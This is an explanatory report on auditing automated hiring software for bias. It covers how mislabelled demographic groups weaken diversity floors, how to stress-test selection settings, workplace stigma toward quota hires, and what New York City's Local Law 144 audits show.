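HireVue reported that the software that inferred group labels for the teaching study was right for 87% to 99% of people, depending on the trait. Its errors matter more when a group is small, because most of the people it mislabels come from the large group. The next table shows how many people with a group's label belong to that group, assuming the software is equally accurate for everyone and each trait has two categories.

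| Group's share of the pool | Accuracy | People with the label who belong to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (sex) | 99% | 99% |
| 20% (ethnicity) | 87% | 63% |
| 14% (age) | 91% | 62% |

A floor based on the second row can have almost no effect. Suppose 1,000 people, 200 of them from group B, apply for 100 places, and B's average score is half a standard deviation below A's. If the employer sets a floor of 20 places for B, B gets 20 places when the labels are correct. But with labels that are 87% accurate, the top 100 by score already include about 20 people labelled B, 12 of whom are actually from A. The software then reports that the floor has been met, although only about nine people from B are selected.

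Wrong labels can make a diversity requirement harmful. Mehrotra and Celis (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, simulated 500 people competing for 100 places. A minority group made up 40% of the pool, and the two groups were equally qualified. Of the people labelled as minority, 40% belonged to the majority, while 10% of the majority labels were wrong. The goal was to give each group half the places.

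Without any constraint, about 40 places went to the minority. A hard constraint selected 50 people with the minority label, but only 30 of them belonged to the minority. Another five minority members came from the people labelled as majority, so the total was 35. A strong penalty on the same labels did about as badly.

Mehrotra and Celis propose replacing each label with a probability. Five people who each have a 60% chance of belonging to the minority then count as three towards the floor. In the simulation, this brought the groups to within about eight places of each other. The probabilities also have to take the score into account. If A applicants generally score higher, a high scorer labelled B is more likely than a low scorer labelled B to be a mislabelled member of A. In a second simulation, with lower scores for one group, the method stayed close to the target however many labels were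 wrong. A version that ignored the scores did little better than no constraint once the labels became very unreliable.

The method's proven guarantee is much weaker than the results of these experiments. For two groups, the guarantee holds with 95% probability only if the employer fills about 1,500 places, and even then the result can miss the target by about a fifth of the places. The method also uses guesses about race or sex to choose between real applicants, which raises the same legal problems as using recorded labels.

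An employer can test the software's labels by asking a sample of applicants to state their own group and comparing the answers. It should measure accuracy separately for each group and for high scorers, since an overall figure hides the errors that matter most.

### Change the settings and the applicants

The last check is to rerun the system with a slightly different penalty weight, a different cut-off and new applicants. In the teaching study, at a weight of 3, the gap between Black and white applicants' scores implies an impact ratio of 0.90 if half of white applicants pass, 0.81 if 15% pass and 0.76 if 5% pass. Even with nearly 10,000 people in the test data, the 95% range for that gap corresponds to ratios from 0.74 to 0.90 at the 15% pass rate, so an employer that reported 0.81 as compliant would be claiming more than the data support.

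Settings that suit one set of applicants may not suit another. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that assesses individual decisions for bias and uses a threshold to decide which ones people should review. If the threshold is too sensitive, reviewers get more cases than they can handle, and if it is too lax, the tool misses real harm. A threshold tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another, so the paper recommends setting it afresh for each employer, using a sample with known labels.

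An employer can also vary the share of poor hires it will accept. *Diversifying conformal selections* (Nair, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses past candidates with known performance to choose the most diverse set that keeps the expected share of low performers below a chosen limit. On a hiring dataset, higher limits produced more diverse selections. Managers may find a limit such as "up to one poor hire in ten" easier to discuss than a penalty weight. The method cannot guarantee the limit if new applicants differ from past ones, or if the employer has performance records only for the people it hired.

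In each of these tests, a system fails if it meets its target only at one exact setting, because small changes in the next applicant pool will undo the result.

### How colleagues see people selected under a quota

A requirement can meet its goals in the selection data and still harm the people it selects if colleagues assume they are less able. In *Presumed Incompetent?* (Heilman, Block and Lucas, 1992), students judged a new employee less competent when the description linked the hire to affirmative action. Working men made the same judgement about real colleagues who they believed had benefited from it. *The Stigma of Affirmative Action* (Leslie, Mayer and Kravitz, 2014), which combines many such studies, also found that beneficiaries could come to doubt their own ability.

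People's reactions depend on the form of the rule. *Type of Affirmative Action Policy* (Heilman, Battle and colleagues, 1998) found much milder reactions when people knew that merit had played a central part in the choice. This supports using tie-breaks, limiting how many points can be lost to a requirement, and telling staff about both. However, much of this research uses students or invented employees, and it predates automated shortlists.

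Experience may also reduce the stigma. In West Bengal, India, the law reserved the leadership of randomly chosen village councils for women. *Powerful Women* (Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2009) found that men who had lived under a woman leader judged women leaders more favourably, and that women later won more unreserved seats. Attitudes may change more easily there than in an office, because voters see a council's work for years.

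Stigma also complicates the test for differential prediction. If managers mark people down because they think a quota got them the job, their performance ratings fall while the model's scores stay the same, and the model appears to overrate the group. An employer should check whether ratings drop after it announces a requirement while more objective results do not.

### What public bias audits reveal

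New York City's audit law gives outsiders a rare view of these systems. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. An earlier study of 13 audit reports, *Null Compliance* (2024), found that 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each report contained about 30 ratios, and a single low one puts an audit in the 53%.

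Missing labels make the reassuring ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several, unlabelled applicants outnumbered labelled ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unlabelled people belonged to the group in question, which they admit is unlikely. If the unlabelled people resembled the rest of the pool, the figure would be 28%.

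Some audits reveal nothing about real hiring. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few records, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Auditors may pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

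For software that gives scores, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. A group whose scores vary less can be as likely as another group to score above the median but only 0.4 times as likely to score in the top 5%, where the employer chooses. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells audits, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

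People who carry out audits also report problems. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) cite unreliable data and the narrow range of groups covered, among others. *Auditing Work* (2024), which drew on 16 interviews with experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. New York City has since agreed to most of the changes state auditors recommended, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Stricter enforcement should produce more audits, but the required figures would still not show who lost a place or whether the scores predict good work.
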